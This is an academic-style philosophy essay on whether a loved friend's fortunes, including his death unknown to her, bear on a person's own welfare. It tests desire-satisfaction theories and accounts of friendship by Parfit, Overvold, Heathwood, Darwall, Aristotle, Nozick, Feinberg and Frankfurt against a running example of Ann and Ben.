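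Unlike Alice at the dance, Ann would not spend her time in the garden wishing she were somewhere else. Most people would say that she gives up a good life for Ben, and would say it as confidently as they do about the father. Heathwood has shown that the simple theory allows for many sacrifices, and he does not claim that it needs no refinement. But it does not allow for this sacrifice, because it counts a desire about Ben in full even when Ann will never find out that it is frustrated. Fully solving the problem of self-sacrifice therefore requires solving the problem of remote desires.

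### What this does to the argument about Ben

The choice between the two theories also matters when Ben dies. On Life Preferentism, if Ann would prefer a life in which Ben lives, that is enough to make that life better for her. On Desire Satisfactionism, his death is bad for her overall only if it leaves her with a smaller balance of satisfaction over the rest of her life. If she stops wishing that he were alive and makes new friends, the balance may recover.

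If Ann had heard that Ben had drowned, she might have grieved for a year and then gradually stopped wishing him alive. Because she never hears, she goes on wanting him to be alive until she dies, and every day she fails to get what she wants. On this view, then, Ben's death may frustrate her desire for longer than it would have if she had known about it. The pain of grief could still make knowing worse for her overall, but it is hard to believe that ignorance prolongs any part of her loss.

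Changes in Ann's desires also matter. In a case that Heathwood calls the Brand-New Life, a billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you, and to give you a pill that will gradually make you want all of it. Your present life is good but has its share of unfulfilled desires, and some people will feel that your present life is still better for you. Now suppose Ann takes a pill that makes her indifferent to Ben a week before he dies. His death frustrates none of her desires, so if only the desires she has at the time count, she loses nothing. If that seems wrong, we may want to judge her loss by what she cared about before she took the pill. But then the theory must explain why those desires count when she no longer has them, even though its defender hoped to deal with the stranger on the train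 by ignoring past desires.

Adding up desires creates a further problem. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you have an extremely strong desire for another injection and satisfy it at once. The drug gives you no pleasure, and you would rather not be an addict. A theory that adds up all your desires still implies that the addiction greatly improves your life. If desires about other people count too, Ann could similarly improve her life by acquiring strong wishes for the survival of very healthy distant strangers.

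Parfit proposes to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. That answers the objection about the addict, who would prefer a life without the drug. But suppose Ann would prefer a life in which she nurses Ben to one in which she leaves him, whichever she actually led. If such a preference counts even when she has it for Ben's sake, nursing him is once again no sacrifice for her. So a defender of the unrestricted view seems to face either the addict objection or the self-sacrifice objection. Parfit avoids this dilemma because he also favours counting only preferences about one's own life.

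### Helping Ann by giving her what she wants

Despite its trouble with sacrifice, the unrestricted view has the attraction of fitting a natural idea of helping someone. Suppose a benefactor wants to do something for Ann, and can pay either for a holiday for her or for a treatment that gives Ben a slightly better chance of recovery. Ann understands both options perfectly and begs him to choose the treatment, and she would not change her mind if she learned more or thought about it for longer. If he sends her on holiday anyway, because it will do more for her welfare, she will be angry, and with some reason.

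Tomasik regards the preference view as more or less the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants people to satisfy his preferences rather than always make him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. On this kind of theory, the benefactor helps Ann most by doing what she would want him to do if she were fully informed, even though what she wants is about Ben.

How bad it is to insist on the holiday depends partly on what makes something good for a person. If there are facts about this that don't depend on anybody's attitudes, the benefactor may know better than Ann what is good for her, and this is a familiar case of paternalism. If there are no such facts, he has just decided that he wants Ann to have holidays, and he gives her one although she would rather have something else.

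But a benefactor who fulfils people's preferences, whatever they are about, must be willing to serve some unattractive ones. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists who may prefer that nature remain untouched, even if no human being is there to observe it and multitudes of animals suffer as a result. Parfit imagines a man who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life in which he causes other people as much pain as he can, undetected. A benefactor could refuse to help this man because his victims have stronger preferences against it. But if the benefactor adds up preferences impartially, that is his only reason to refuse, and he must still regret that the man's preference goes unfulfilled.

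Tomasik thinks that most preferences that appear perverse are probably just not idealised, meaning that people would lose them if they were better informed. But he admits that there is more than one way to idealise a preference, and that different ways may give significantly different results. Parfit does not think that one can defend a theory against the imagined cases by pointing out that real people would never have such preferences, because anyone who accepts that the sadist's life would be bad for him has already given up the theory.

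The benefactor can justify paying for Ben's treatment without the unrestricted view. He can pay because Ann asked him to and because he takes what she cares about seriously. He need not suppose that it will make her own life go better. Similarly, people look after somebody else's child as a favour to a friend who is worried about the family, though the child may be the only one who benefits.

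## Counting only preferences about one's own life

The benefactor who pays for Ben's treatment gives Ann what she wants, but may not make her life any better. Restricted views allow for this by counting only some of her preferences towards her welfare. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, thinks there is a perfectly natural sense in which many people have preferences whose satisfaction is not in their interest. It is hard to find a rule that identifies these preferences. A good rule would allow for self-sacrifice, and it would not imply that a stranger's recovery benefits someone who never hears of it. But it also should not imply that Ann loses nothing when her friend dies. The rule must classify three of Ann's preferences: that Ben fare well, that he exist, and that she be with him.

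### Sympathy and commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others in *Rational Fools* (1977), a critique of the assumption that people always act in their own interest. In sympathy, another person's condition affects one's own welfare. In commitment, one acts for another person even though doing so lowers one's own welfare. Suppose Ben is in prison. If thinking about him there keeps Ann awake, she sympathises with him. If she sleeps soundly but gives up her weekends to campaign for his release because she thinks the sentence unjust, she acts from commitment.

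Sen called actions based on sympathy egoistic, since someone who relieves a friend's distress may also be relieving her own. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, distinguishes the feeling of sympathy from actions based on it. If Ann lies awake over Ben's imprisonment but does nothing about it, his imprisonment still makes her life worse through the distress she feels, even though there is no action to call egoistic.

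The unrestricted view seems to leave little room for commitment, as well as for self-sacrifice. Sen resists this kind of conclusion in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, where he argues that people can have good reason to pursue things other than their self-interest, however broadly we define self-interest.

So a restricted view should probably count what Ann suffers through sympathy and leave out what she wants from commitment. But Sen's distinction cannot serve as the rule, because we have to know what Ann's welfare consists in before we can tell whether Ben's condition affects it. Her motives don't settle this either, since she could nurse Ben purely out of duty and have the happiest year of her life. Peacock concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in why a person chooses, rather than in how the choice affects her welfare.

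### Preferences that need Ann to exist

Overvold counts a desire as bearing on Ann's self-interest only if it is a rational desire for something that logically could not be the case at a given time unless she existed then. He calls her an "essential constituent" of such outcomes. The act in her self-interest is the one she would most want to perform if she knew all the features and outcomes of her options and were moved only by desires of this kind.

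The rule excludes Ann's wishes that Ben recover and that he exist, because both could come true in a world without her. Her wish for his company counts, because she can't be with him unless she exists. Excluding the first two wishes makes sacrifice possible again. When Ann gave up comfort worth 5 units to satisfy a preference about Ben worth 8, she came out 3 units ahead on the unrestricted view. If the 8 units don't count, she is 5 units worse off.

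Ben's death can still harm Ann on this view. Overvold allows that outside events may affect a person's welfare through their effects, and Ann wants to avoid grief and to keep Ben's company, both of which involve her. But if he drowns off his island after their final goodbye and she never hears of it, she loses nothing. Hedonism implies the same, but the two views differ on the undetected twin. If the twin took Ben's place next door, Ann would feel no different, but on this view she would still be worse off, because she wanted to be with Ben and wouldn't be.

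Heathwood objects that the rule excludes too much, including a football fan's desire that her team win. Any hedonist would count the pleasure she takes in a victory, so Heathwood thinks a preference theorist should count the corresponding desire. This argument isn't decisive, because the fan's pleasure cannot exist without her. Overvold can therefore count her desire to enjoy the win, and he has to exclude only a win she never hears about. Heathwood's example of devoted parents is more troubling, because they seem to benefit when their children do well, and it is odd to attribute all of this benefit to the parents' enjoyment of the news.

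The rule also excludes too little. Robert Adams pointed out that love of truthfulness can lead someone to tell the truth even when doing so greatly harms her and benefits nobody else. She could not tell the truth unless she existed, so on Overvold's rule her desire to do so counts towards her self-interest. Similarly, Ann might want to nurse Ben herself, rather than just want somebody to nurse him, because she thinks a friend should. If that desire has a weight of 8, she again comes out 3 units ahead, and the rule implies that she makes no sacrifice.

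Richard Brandt had accepted Overvold's objection to his own earlier theory, but not the rule Overvold proposed as a remedy. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he called the rule counterintuitive and argued for giving up the desire theory altogether, partly because we don't think an event worthwhile if we don't like it when it happens.

### Preferences about how Ann's life goes

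Parfit proposed a different restriction, which he called the Success Theory. It counts all of a person's preferences about her own life, even when fulfilling them makes no difference to her experience. If Ann strongly wants not to be deceived, the forged letters are bad for her even if she never finds out.

He explains what the theory excludes by imagining that he is an exile who can never hear from his children. He wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing, this is not bad for him, because the desire was about the child's life. But suppose he had also tried hard to give his children a good start, and one is now unemployable because of the education he chose, another has had a breakdown, and a third has become a petty thief. If these failures are partly the result of his mistakes as a parent, they are bad for him even though he knows nothing of them,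 because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent.

Ann's wishes that Ben exist and fare well don't count, because they are like the exile's wish for his children, but her wish to be with him does. Suppose, though, that Ann repaired the boat in which Ben drowns, that she badly wanted to make it safe for him, and that she knows nothing of the drowning. If he drowns because she left a plank loose, her life has gone worse, because she has failed at something she cared about. Her life has not gone worse if he drowns in a freak storm that would have sunk any boat, even though her wish that he live is just as strong.

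The Success Theory and Overvold's rule also differ on whether events after a person's death can affect how well her life went. Parfit argues that if it doesn't matter that the exile never learns of his failure, it can't matter that he is dead, since his death only ensures that he never learns. So if Ann dies and the loose plank drowns Ben a year later, the Success Theory implies that she had a worse life. Overvold's rule excludes this, because Ben can drown when Ann no longer exists.

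Parfit's examples suggest that another person's fate matters to one's welfare when it decides whether one's own efforts succeeded. This has rather strange results. Suppose a surgeon who has no affection for Ben wants very much to operate on him well, but kills him by mistake. Apart from grief and lost company, the surgeon loses something and Ann, who has loved Ben for thirty years, does not. A defender could accept this because the surgeon's own work has gone badly, while in Ann's case only Ben's life has. But then Ann's love for Ben gives her no stake in his survival unless she has been trying to help him survive.

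### "My friend Ben lives"

Parfit admits that it may be unclear what his restriction excludes. Ann might say that she wants her friend Ben to live. This desire is about Ben, but it is also about Ann, since Ben is her friend. The exile might similarly claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit also considers a more general rewording, in which someone wants his own life to be such that all his desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. If that counted as a desire about his own life, the Success Theory would seem to coincide with the unrestricted view.

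Rewording a preference defeats Overvold's rule just as easily. Let A be the claim that Ann exists at some time and B the claim that Ben is alive then. B does not entail A, so the rule excludes Ann's wish for B. But "A and B" does entail A, so the rule counts her wish that she and Ben both be alive then. Nearly everyone who wants a friend to live also wants to be alive along with that friend.

Parfit replies that reworded desires are not really about one's own life. He compares them to what philosophers call Cambridge changes. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but this does not really change Confucius. In the same way, the avalanche makes it true of the exile that he is someone whose child has died, without really changing his life.

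The comparison helps with Confucius but much less with Ann. A woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow at that moment, though nothing in her has changed, and most people would say that becoming a widow is an important event in her life. Parfit can't require a change in the person herself either, because he counts the failures of the exile's children as bad for the exile, though nothing in the exile changes. The example of Confucius shows that some facts about a person have nothing to do with how her life goes, but it doesn't give us a way to tell which ones.

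We could instead test whether the rewording adds anything to what Ann wants. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, treats egoism as a thesis about the objects of a person's desires. It is easy to describe the object of Ann's desire so that she appears in the description, but she may be irrelevant to why she wants it. If she is, she should want Ben to live just as much in a world where she has died. With V as before for how highly a fully informed Ann would rank an outcome, calculate

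[V(both alive) − V(only Ann alive)] − [V(only Ben alive) − V(neither alive)].

The first bracket is how much Ben's survival matters to Ann if she is alive, and the second is how much it matters to her if she is not. If the two are equal, her wish that both of them be alive is a wish for her own life plus a wish for his, and the restriction should ignore the wish for his. Suppose Ben's survival is worth 10 units to her if she lives and 7 if she doesn't. Then 7 of the 10 units don't depend on her being alive, and only the other 3 could be a preference about her own life.

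This deals with the artificial rewordings, but it is not a complete test of which preferences are about one's own life. The remaining 3 units might come from a promise to look after Ben for as long as she lives, and so reflect a duty rather than something she wants for herself. And Parfit's exile would want to have been a successful parent whether or not he was still alive, so the difference could be zero for a preference that Parfit counts as about one's own life.

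Other preferences about both people involve no trick. Ann may want her friendship with Ben to continue, which is different from separately wanting Ben and herself to be alive. Her part in the friendship is as essential as his. A restricted view should count this preference, which gives Ann a stake in Ben's survival that she would not have in a stranger's. But because her stake is in the friendship, it does not follow that everything good or bad for Ben is also good or bad for her.

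### What Ann wants on her own behalf

Some restrictions concern for whose sake Ann wants something, rather than what she wants. Heathwood finds an early one in Henry Sidgwick, who considered only what a person desires for himself, not what he desires benevolently for others. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* summarises a more elaborate version by Richard Arneson. Arneson measures a person's welfare by how far her self-regarding preferences are satisfied, but he counts only those she would have if she reasoned ideally about what she wanted for herself, which means calmly, knowing everything relevant, without mistakes and for as long as was useful. He intended this as a public standard of welfare that would not commit the state to any view of what is good for people, and he compared it to an empty basket that each person fills for herself.

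If Ann were asked what she wanted for herself, she would probably mention Ben's company. She might add that she wants him to fare well for his sake. Her wish that he exist is harder to classify, because people also say they could not bear a world without someone they love. The wish may be partly for Ben's sake and partly for her own, and on Arneson's standard only the part for her own sake should count. An advantage of this approach is that rewording the preference doesn't change whether it counts, since "I want my friend Ben to live" can still be a wish for Ben's sake.

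But the approach requires us to understand what it is to want something on one's own behalf. Voorhoeve gives no test for this, and for simplicity he discusses only people who, from the perspective of their self-interest, are indifferent to how others fare, which excludes Ann. If she must work out what would be good for her before she can prefer it, her preferences only reflect her welfare and don't determine it. Heathwood objects similarly to a theory that defines a person's good by the wishes of an ideal adviser whose sole aim is that person's well-being.

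Voorhoeve's own criticism is that people also have preferences about what to prefer. He thinks deep friendship involves enjoying a friend's company, helping her, and being prepared to take steps to maintain one's attitudes towards her. So Ann wants to go on caring about Ben, and this preference is clearly about herself. It explains what might be bad about the pill that would make her indifferent to him. But Ben's death need not frustrate this preference, because people can go on caring about the dead.

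Even then, it is unclear which of her preferences we should use to judge the life after the pill. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. On Voorhoeve's scale, the possibility a person considers best gets 1 and the one they consider worst gets 0. Any other possibility gets p if the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. As an artist, Paul gives the banker's life 0.3, but as a banker he would give it 1. Ann might likewise give a life of indifference to Ben 0.3 before taking the pill and 1 afterwards. Using the earlier figure ignores how she will see her own interests, while using the later one ignores her present interest in what kind of person she becomes. Voorhoeve thinks any preference-based measure will have one of these drawbacks, and he suggests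 using a list of goods that people with many different conceptions of welfare would recognise.

### Attraction and awareness

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects all of these restrictions but defends one of his own. He takes an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and Gosling visits him with a sinking heart. Gosling would say that he did not want to visit the man at all. But he went freely, so there seems to be a sense in which he most wanted to visit.

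Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. A person wants something in the behavioural sense if she is disposed to try to get it, and the desire's strength depends on what she would choose over what. She wants it in the other sense if she is genuinely attracted to it, and the desire's strength is how much the thing appeals to her. Economists have tended to use the behavioural sense, partly because they can observe choices. According to Heathwood, only the satisfaction of genuine attractions adds to a person's welfare.

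Suppose Ann and Ben have one slice of pizza left. Ann badly wants it, but she says she is full and lets Ben have it. She craves it all evening but doesn't regret her choice. She did what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, but the idea of Ben eating the slice didn't appeal to her, so she made a sacrifice. If she had been delighted to see him eat it and would have felt guilty eating it herself, giving it to him might have been best for her. Heathwood thinks this is the right result.

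Under the proposal, each of Ann's three preferences counts to the extent that what she prefers appeals to her. If she truly cares about Ben, it can be worse for her if he suffers or dies, and her preference needs no rewording. If she helps him only because she thinks she ought to, his recovery doesn't benefit her. This distinction is close to the one between sympathy and commitment, and it is probably the view's most attractive feature.

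It also helps with the strong wishes about healthy strangers that seemed to offer Ann an easy way to improve her life. Heathwood describes Lois, who hears someone in a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and she would pay more to avoid this than for almost anything else she wants that day. But she knows it won't happen and can't feel anything about it, so Heathwood denies that she benefits from not being eaten. If she came to think that an attack was possible, her aversion would grow and escaping would benefit her. Ann would probably feel as little about the survival of strangers who are in no danger.

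The same reasoning seems to imply that Ben's being alive does Ann the most good when she is afraid of losing him. On an ordinary day she takes his existence for granted and may feel no more about it than Lois does about dinosaurs, but when he is seriously ill, she wholeheartedly wants him to live. Heathwood could reply that the fear is itself bad for Ann, so the week of his illness is not good for her overall. But many people would say that having Ben alive was worth as much to her all along, and that the illness only made her notice it.

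Attraction alone doesn't solve the problem of the stranger on the train, since one can feel warmly about someone one will never hear of again. Heathwood therefore adds a separate restriction to things that enter the person's awareness. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats whether to require awareness as one of the most important choices facing a desire theorist. The restriction excludes the stranger's recovery if the person never hears of it, but allows that it would benefit someone who did. Heathwood acknowledges the drawback that an affair by Ann's husband doesn't harm her if she never discovers it and it affects nothing else in her life.

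It also matters whether the awareness has to be accurate, though neither version of the view gives the intuitive answer in all of these cases. If Ann only needs to believe that she has what she wants, then Ben's drowning off his island is no loss to her, and going to prison in his place is a sacrifice, because in her garden she would have believed that he was free. But the forged letters are then as good for her as real ones. If her belief must also be true, the real letters are better. But then she stops benefiting from Ben's being alive when he drowns, and confessing in his place might again be no sacrifice.

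### What someone who cares about Ann should want

Stephen Darwall starts from care for Ann rather than from her preferences. He holds that something is good for her if and only if anyone who cares about her should want it for her sake. In *Self-Interest and Self-Concern*, Darwall (1997) argues that this explains why not everything a person rationally desires is part of her good. What Ann sensibly wants may differ from what she or anyone else would sensibly want insofar as they care about her.

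*Welfare's Normativity*, the opening chapter of Darwall's later book on welfare, adds that someone may care very little about herself, either because other things matter more to her or because she is depressed and feels she isn't worth caring about. Suppose Ann is depressed. She still wants Ben to thrive, but she no longer thinks it matters whether she sees him. A theory based on her current preferences gives little weight to her wish for his company. On Darwall's account, seeing Ben may be as good for her as ever, because her sister, who cares about her, should still want it for her.

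The table shows how each rule treats Ann's three preferences, ignoring any effect Ben's fate has on her through grief or lost company.

| What makes a preference count, or a thing good for Ann | Ben fares well | Ben exists | Ann is with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fulfilment requires Ann to exist | No | No | Yes |
| It is about Ann's own life | Only if it bears on her own efforts | Only if it bears on her own efforts | Yes |
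| She would have it on her own behalf after ideal deliberation | Probably not | Perhaps in part | Yes |
| The thing genuinely attracts her | Yes, if it does | Yes, if it does | Yes, if it does |
| She is aware of its fulfilment | Yes, if she is | Yes, if she is | Yes, if she is |
| Someone who cares about Ann should want it for her sake | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

The disputed entries depend on what caring involves. Suppose only Ann's sister, who has never met Ben, hears that he drowned off his island. She may be sorry for him and relieved that Ann will never know, or she may think that something sad has happened to Ann. Both reactions seem natural for someone who cares about Ann, and we cannot tell from Darwall's formula which is right. If caring about Ann simply means wanting what is good for her, the formula is circular. Darwall's answer is to reverse the usual order and explain a person's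 good in terms of care for her. This requires that we can recognise care without already knowing what is good for someone, which seems possible in ordinary cases but is less help with the drowning.

A critic could also argue that caring about Ann includes caring about what matters to her. Her sister should then want Ben to live, for Ann's sake, simply because Ann wants it so much, and this is nearly the unrestricted view again. A defender can reply that her sister honours Ann's wishes out of respect, which differs from care. Parents, for instance, may respect a grown child's decision to take a dangerous job while wishing, for the child's sake, that she had wanted something else. This distinction is plausible, but it is hard to apply to a wish as central to Ann's life as her wish for Ben to live.

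The case is clearer if Ann knows that Ben has died. Even if Ann is cheerful again after two months, her sister may still feel sorry for her, most naturally because Ann no longer has her friend, rather than because one of her preferences has gone unfulfilled.

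## Friendship as a part of one's own good

If Ann's sister is right to be sorry that Ann no longer has her friend, then perhaps Ann has lost something because of what friendship is, whichever of her preferences count. But when Ben dies, the friendship ends and someone she loves comes to harm, and either could be bad for her in this way.

A friendship can end without harm to the friend, and the reverse is also possible. If Ben finds more amusing friends abroad and stops answering Ann's letters, the friendship ends although he is thriving. If he goes blind and they see as much of each other as ever, he is harmed but the friendship continues. Let R be what Ann loses because the friendship ends, and H what she loses because Ben is harmed, leaving aside her grief and any practical losses. Then Ann loses R if Ben deserts her, H if he goes blind, and R + H if he dies. Either amount might be zero,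 and an argument that one is greater than zero often doesn't show that the other is.

### The friend as another self

Aristotle calls a friend "another self" because he thinks friendship grows out of the attitudes a good person has toward himself. Such a person wishes himself well for his own sake, wants to go on living, and enjoys his own company. He has much the same attitudes toward his friend. Having these attitudes does not by itself make the friend's life good for him, since Ann could want Ben to live as much as she wants to live herself and still gain nothing from his being alive.

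Aristotle's argument that she does gain comes later, when he asks whether a happy person needs friends. Some people said no, because a happy person already has everything good. Aristotle finds it strange to leave out friends, whom people think the greatest of external goods, and adds that nobody would choose to have the whole world on condition of being alone. His most ambitious argument runs roughly as follows:

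1. For a good person, being alive is good, and for human beings it consists mainly in perceiving and thinking.
2. Someone who perceives or thinks is aware of doing so, and is therefore aware of being alive.
3. This awareness is pleasant, because it is awareness of something good in oneself.
4. A good person is related to his friend as he is to himself.
5. So his friend's being alive is as desirable for him as his own, or almost as desirable, and he needs to be aware of it.

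Friends get this awareness by living together, which for human beings means sharing discussion and thought, not just feeding in the same place like cattle. If the argument works, it mainly supports R, because it shows that a happy person needs a shared life. Ann loses that whether Ben dies or merely leaves. She loses it when he leaves for his island, a year before he drowns.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Ann is directly aware of her own thoughts, but she has to listen to Ben to learn his. Aristotle himself uses this difference elsewhere. He says that we can observe our neighbours better than ourselves and so can take pleasure in watching a good friend act well, which is a reason to have a friend who is a different person from oneself.

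Aristotle comes closer to H when he discusses benefactors, who seem to love the people they have helped more than those people love them. He compares them to poets, who love their poems as if they were children, and explains that we exist through activity and that what a person makes is in a sense the maker in activity. If Ann spent years teaching Ben to paint, his blindness might damage something of hers, much as burning a poet's manuscripts harms the poet. As in Parfit's example of the parent who wants to be successful, this depends on what Ann has put into Ben, so the argument gives her no stake in a friend for whom she has done very little.

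Aristotle also advises us to hesitate before inviting friends to share our misfortunes, because it pains them to see us suffer. If Ben followed this advice and hid his blindness from Ann, he would spare her that pain but not H, if there is such a loss, since she would suffer H without knowing.

### Shared well-being

In "Love's Bond", a chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick claims that something like H exists, but he does not extend the claim to ordinary friendship. He thinks that when something bad happens to a friend, it happens to her and one feels sad for her, whereas when something bad happens to a person one loves, something bad happens to oneself as well. The two harms can differ, so Ben's blindness could be bad for Ann but less bad than going blind herself. Nozick allows that one can also love a friend, but if Ann is merely fond of Ben, her sadness is only for him.

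According to Nozick, people in love pool their well-being and some of their decisions, and so form a new entity, which he calls a "we". Each gains an additional identity without losing the old one. In passages that Schmidt (2017) quotes in *Are Lovers Ever One?*, Nozick says that the two can live far apart, have different jobs and feel differently about things. Smith (2011) objects in *Romantic Love* that Nozick has not distinguished romantic love from attitudes that people may have to each other without being romantically involved. But this objection makes Nozick's idea more useful for Ann. If close friends can also form a "we", how far they have joined their lives should matter, not whether we call them friends or lovers.

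Schmidt considers three models of what joining could mean. On the strongest, two people merge into one new thing, as hydrogen and oxygen do when they combine. On another, lovers strive for complete union but can never reach it. On the moderate model, they remain two people but also form something further, as musicians form an orchestra. Schmidt rejects the first two models and thinks even the moderate one has limits as a theory of love.

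Complete fusion can't explain how Ann shares Ben's loss, because it would leave only one person. The moderate model can explain why Ben's blindness is bad for Ann if it damages the life they share, but not if that life is undamaged. Suppose a violinist breaks her wrist. If the orchestra plays worse and has to cancel a tour, the flautist may lose by it. But if the orchestra finds a way to play just as well, it is hard to see why the flautist is worse off merely because she belongs to it. So although Nozick's claim about shared well-being concerns H, the "we" is much better suited to explaining R.

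A common objection to union theories comes from Alan Soble. To care about Ben for his own sake, or to sacrifice herself for him, Ann must be able to tell his interests from hers. As *Personal Love and Intimacy* explains the objection, a lover in a union seems simply to appropriate the other's interests rather than care about the other. Schmidt replies that this is a problem only for complete fusion, because in a moderate union there are still two people, and each can be concerned about the other.

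The same reply helps answer the complaint that shared welfare blurs who has been harmed. Suppose a careless surgeon blinds Ben. If the surgeon restores Ben's sight, that also removes Ann's harm, H, since she suffered it only because Ben was blind. If the surgeon pays Ann a large sum, Ben still can't see. So we can say that Ann is harmed and still regard Ben as the main victim.

*Contemporary Views on Love III*, a set of class notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, argues that linked welfare cannot be all there is to love, because enemies seem to have linked their welfare too, only in reverse, so that what harms the hated person benefits the hater. One could also use the comparison to question whether love links people's welfare at all. If Ann hated Ben and never heard that he had gone blind, few people would say that his blindness had done her any good. Someone who thinks his blindness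 would harm her if she loved him, even if she never heard of it, needs to explain why love should link their welfare when hatred doesn't.

### A stake in Ben's welfare

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, and later in *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to explain how love creates such a link without assuming any union. He starts from the legal idea that to harm someone is to invade one of her interests. Ann has an interest in something if she has a stake in it, meaning that she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Feinberg admits that this is circular as a strict definition. In a passage of the 1984 book that *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* quotes, he calls a person's interests components of her well-being, so that she flourishes or languishes as they do.

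Ann can acquire a stake in Ben's welfare in two ways. She may depend on his help: if Ben pays her rent, his bankruptcy is bad for her, whatever she feels about him. Or she may have "invested" in his welfare a desire so strong, durable and stable that his faring well has become one of her own aims. In that case, Feinberg thinks, anything that harms Ben directly also harms Ann indirectly. He asks whether anyone can doubt that maiming a child harms the child's loving parent.

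On Feinberg's account, wanting something is not enough to create a stake in it. If a hit-and-run driver knocks down a stranger, a witness may be very unhappy and do all he can to help, but the driver has not harmed the witness. Most football fans with no money on the match have no stake in the result either, however badly they want their team to win. Heathwood disagrees, because he thinks a victory makes the fan's evening go better in at least one respect. For Feinberg, a want must be fairly deep-rooted and stable to create a stake, and the person must be able to reasonably hope for its fulfilment and influence it by her own efforts.

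Under these conditions, the man who thinks every week of a stranger he once met has no stake in the stranger's recovery. His wish for it may be very stable, but he can do nothing about it.

The condition about efforts fits love less well. Ann could do a great deal for Ben when he lived next door, but she can do nothing now that he is on his island. It would be odd if she lost her stake in his welfare when he left. A mother whose child has an incurable disease cannot influence the outcome either, and she surely has a stake in it. We could instead require only that a person was able to influence how things went at the time her desire became one of her settled aims. That would include the mother and Ann but still exclude the man who thinks about the stranger.

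On Feinberg's view, Ann can be harmed without knowing it. Her interest is set back if what she wants fails to come about, whether or not she is disappointed. If someone spread lies about Feinberg among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, they would harm his interest in a good reputation even if he never found out. He also thinks that swindlers who cheated his children after his death would harm him. So if Ann still has her stake in Ben, his drowning seems to harm her too.

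The example of the lies doesn't show this, because the lies are about Feinberg himself. Parfit would agree that they might be bad for him, but denied that an avalanche was bad for the exile who didn't know it had killed his child. Feinberg's example of the maimed child is more relevant, but a parent in that position would normally know what had happened, suffer terribly and pay for the child's care. Feinberg says that these elements rarely separate in real life. If we remove the knowledge, suffering and expense, the case is very like the exile's, and the harm to the parent can be doubted.

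### Whether it makes caring about Ben self-interested

If Ann's welfare rises and falls with Ben's, she may seem to help him for her own benefit. Perhaps for this reason, the political philosopher Brian Barry excluded wants about other people from a person's interests. He thought that when people make sacrifices for others, their principles override their interests. Feinberg thinks that writers like Barry are afraid of having to call a man selfish for spending his last cent on a doctor for his sick wife. He replies that an act can be self-interested without being selfish, and classifies acts as follows.

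| Kind of act | Feinberg's example | Does the agent want another's good for its own sake? | Does it promote the agent's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly self-regarding | A man improves his house to enjoy it more and sell it for more | No | Yes |
| Indirectly self-regarding | A gambler who has bet $50,000 on a sick man's recovery pays for the best nursing | No | Yes |
| Other-regarding but self-interested | A parent spends his life savings to protect a child he loves | Yes, at least in part | Yes |
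| Not self-interested | Someone acts from conscience, justice or charity | Sometimes | Not the aim, and it may damage them |

The gambler and the parent may provide the same care. But the gambler would dismiss the nurses if the bookmaker cancelled the bet, while Ann would keep nursing Ben even if she learned that his recovery would do nothing for her. On Feinberg's account, she benefits from his recovery only because she already wanted it for his sake, so the benefit cannot be her original reason for wanting it.

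Feinberg says that a selfish person wrongly pursues his own interests at the expense of other people's. He argues that this gives his view an advantage over Barry's. A parent who unfairly favours his own children over the neighbours' is selfish, but on Barry's view the welfare of the children is not among the parent's interests, so it is hard to see why he would count as selfish. This is a good point about how we use the word "selfish", though Barry could answer that the parent is only unfair.

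The older worry about sacrifice is harder to answer. Feinberg thinks that helping someone we love is often no sacrifice at all. Aristotle goes further and holds that a good man who gives up his wealth, or even his life, for a friend gains the greater good himself, because he gains nobility. If so, Ann gains the greater good when she goes to prison in Ben's place. Feinberg need not agree, because he takes a person's overall interest to be the harmonious advancement of all her interests, and prison would ruin most of Ann's. But if nearly all her interests lay in Ben's welfare, he too might have to say that she was better off in prison, which is no easier to believe than it was on the unrestricted view.

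### Identification, or only concern

Harry Frankfurt offers another way for Ben's interests to become Ann's. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of a particular person, for whom no one else could substitute. The lover also identifies with the beloved, taking his interests as her own, so she benefits or suffers according to how they fare. Unlike Nozick's "we", this doesn't require Ben to love Ann back or the two of them to decide anything together. Frankfurt considers romantic relationships poor examples of love because they have so many distracting elements, and he prefers the example of parents and small children. So Ann could go on identifying with Ben long after he had deserted her. She would already have lost R, and she could still lose H because of his blindness.

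But taking someone's interests as one's own can mean two things. A good lawyer takes her client's interests as her own when she decides what to do. If the client loses his house, she may be sorry, but the loss isn't hers. Frankfurt needs the stronger claim that Ann's own welfare is at stake.

He supports this with the idea that what we love partly makes us who we are. He discusses Agamemnon, who had to choose between his daughter Iphigenia and the army he commanded. Agamemnon loved both, so he would betray himself whichever he gave up. This seems to be a loss for Agamemnon as well as for Iphigenia, but he suffers it by acting against his own love. If Ben drowns in a storm, Ann has not acted against anything she loves, so the example gives no reason to think she suffers the same kind of loss.

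Frankfurt also thinks that loving is good for the lover, but only if she is selfless. This is another answer to the charge of self-interest, since Ann could not get the benefit by aiming at it. His view also suggests that she might lose something when Ben dies even if he had never loved her, because she can still love him but can do much less for him.

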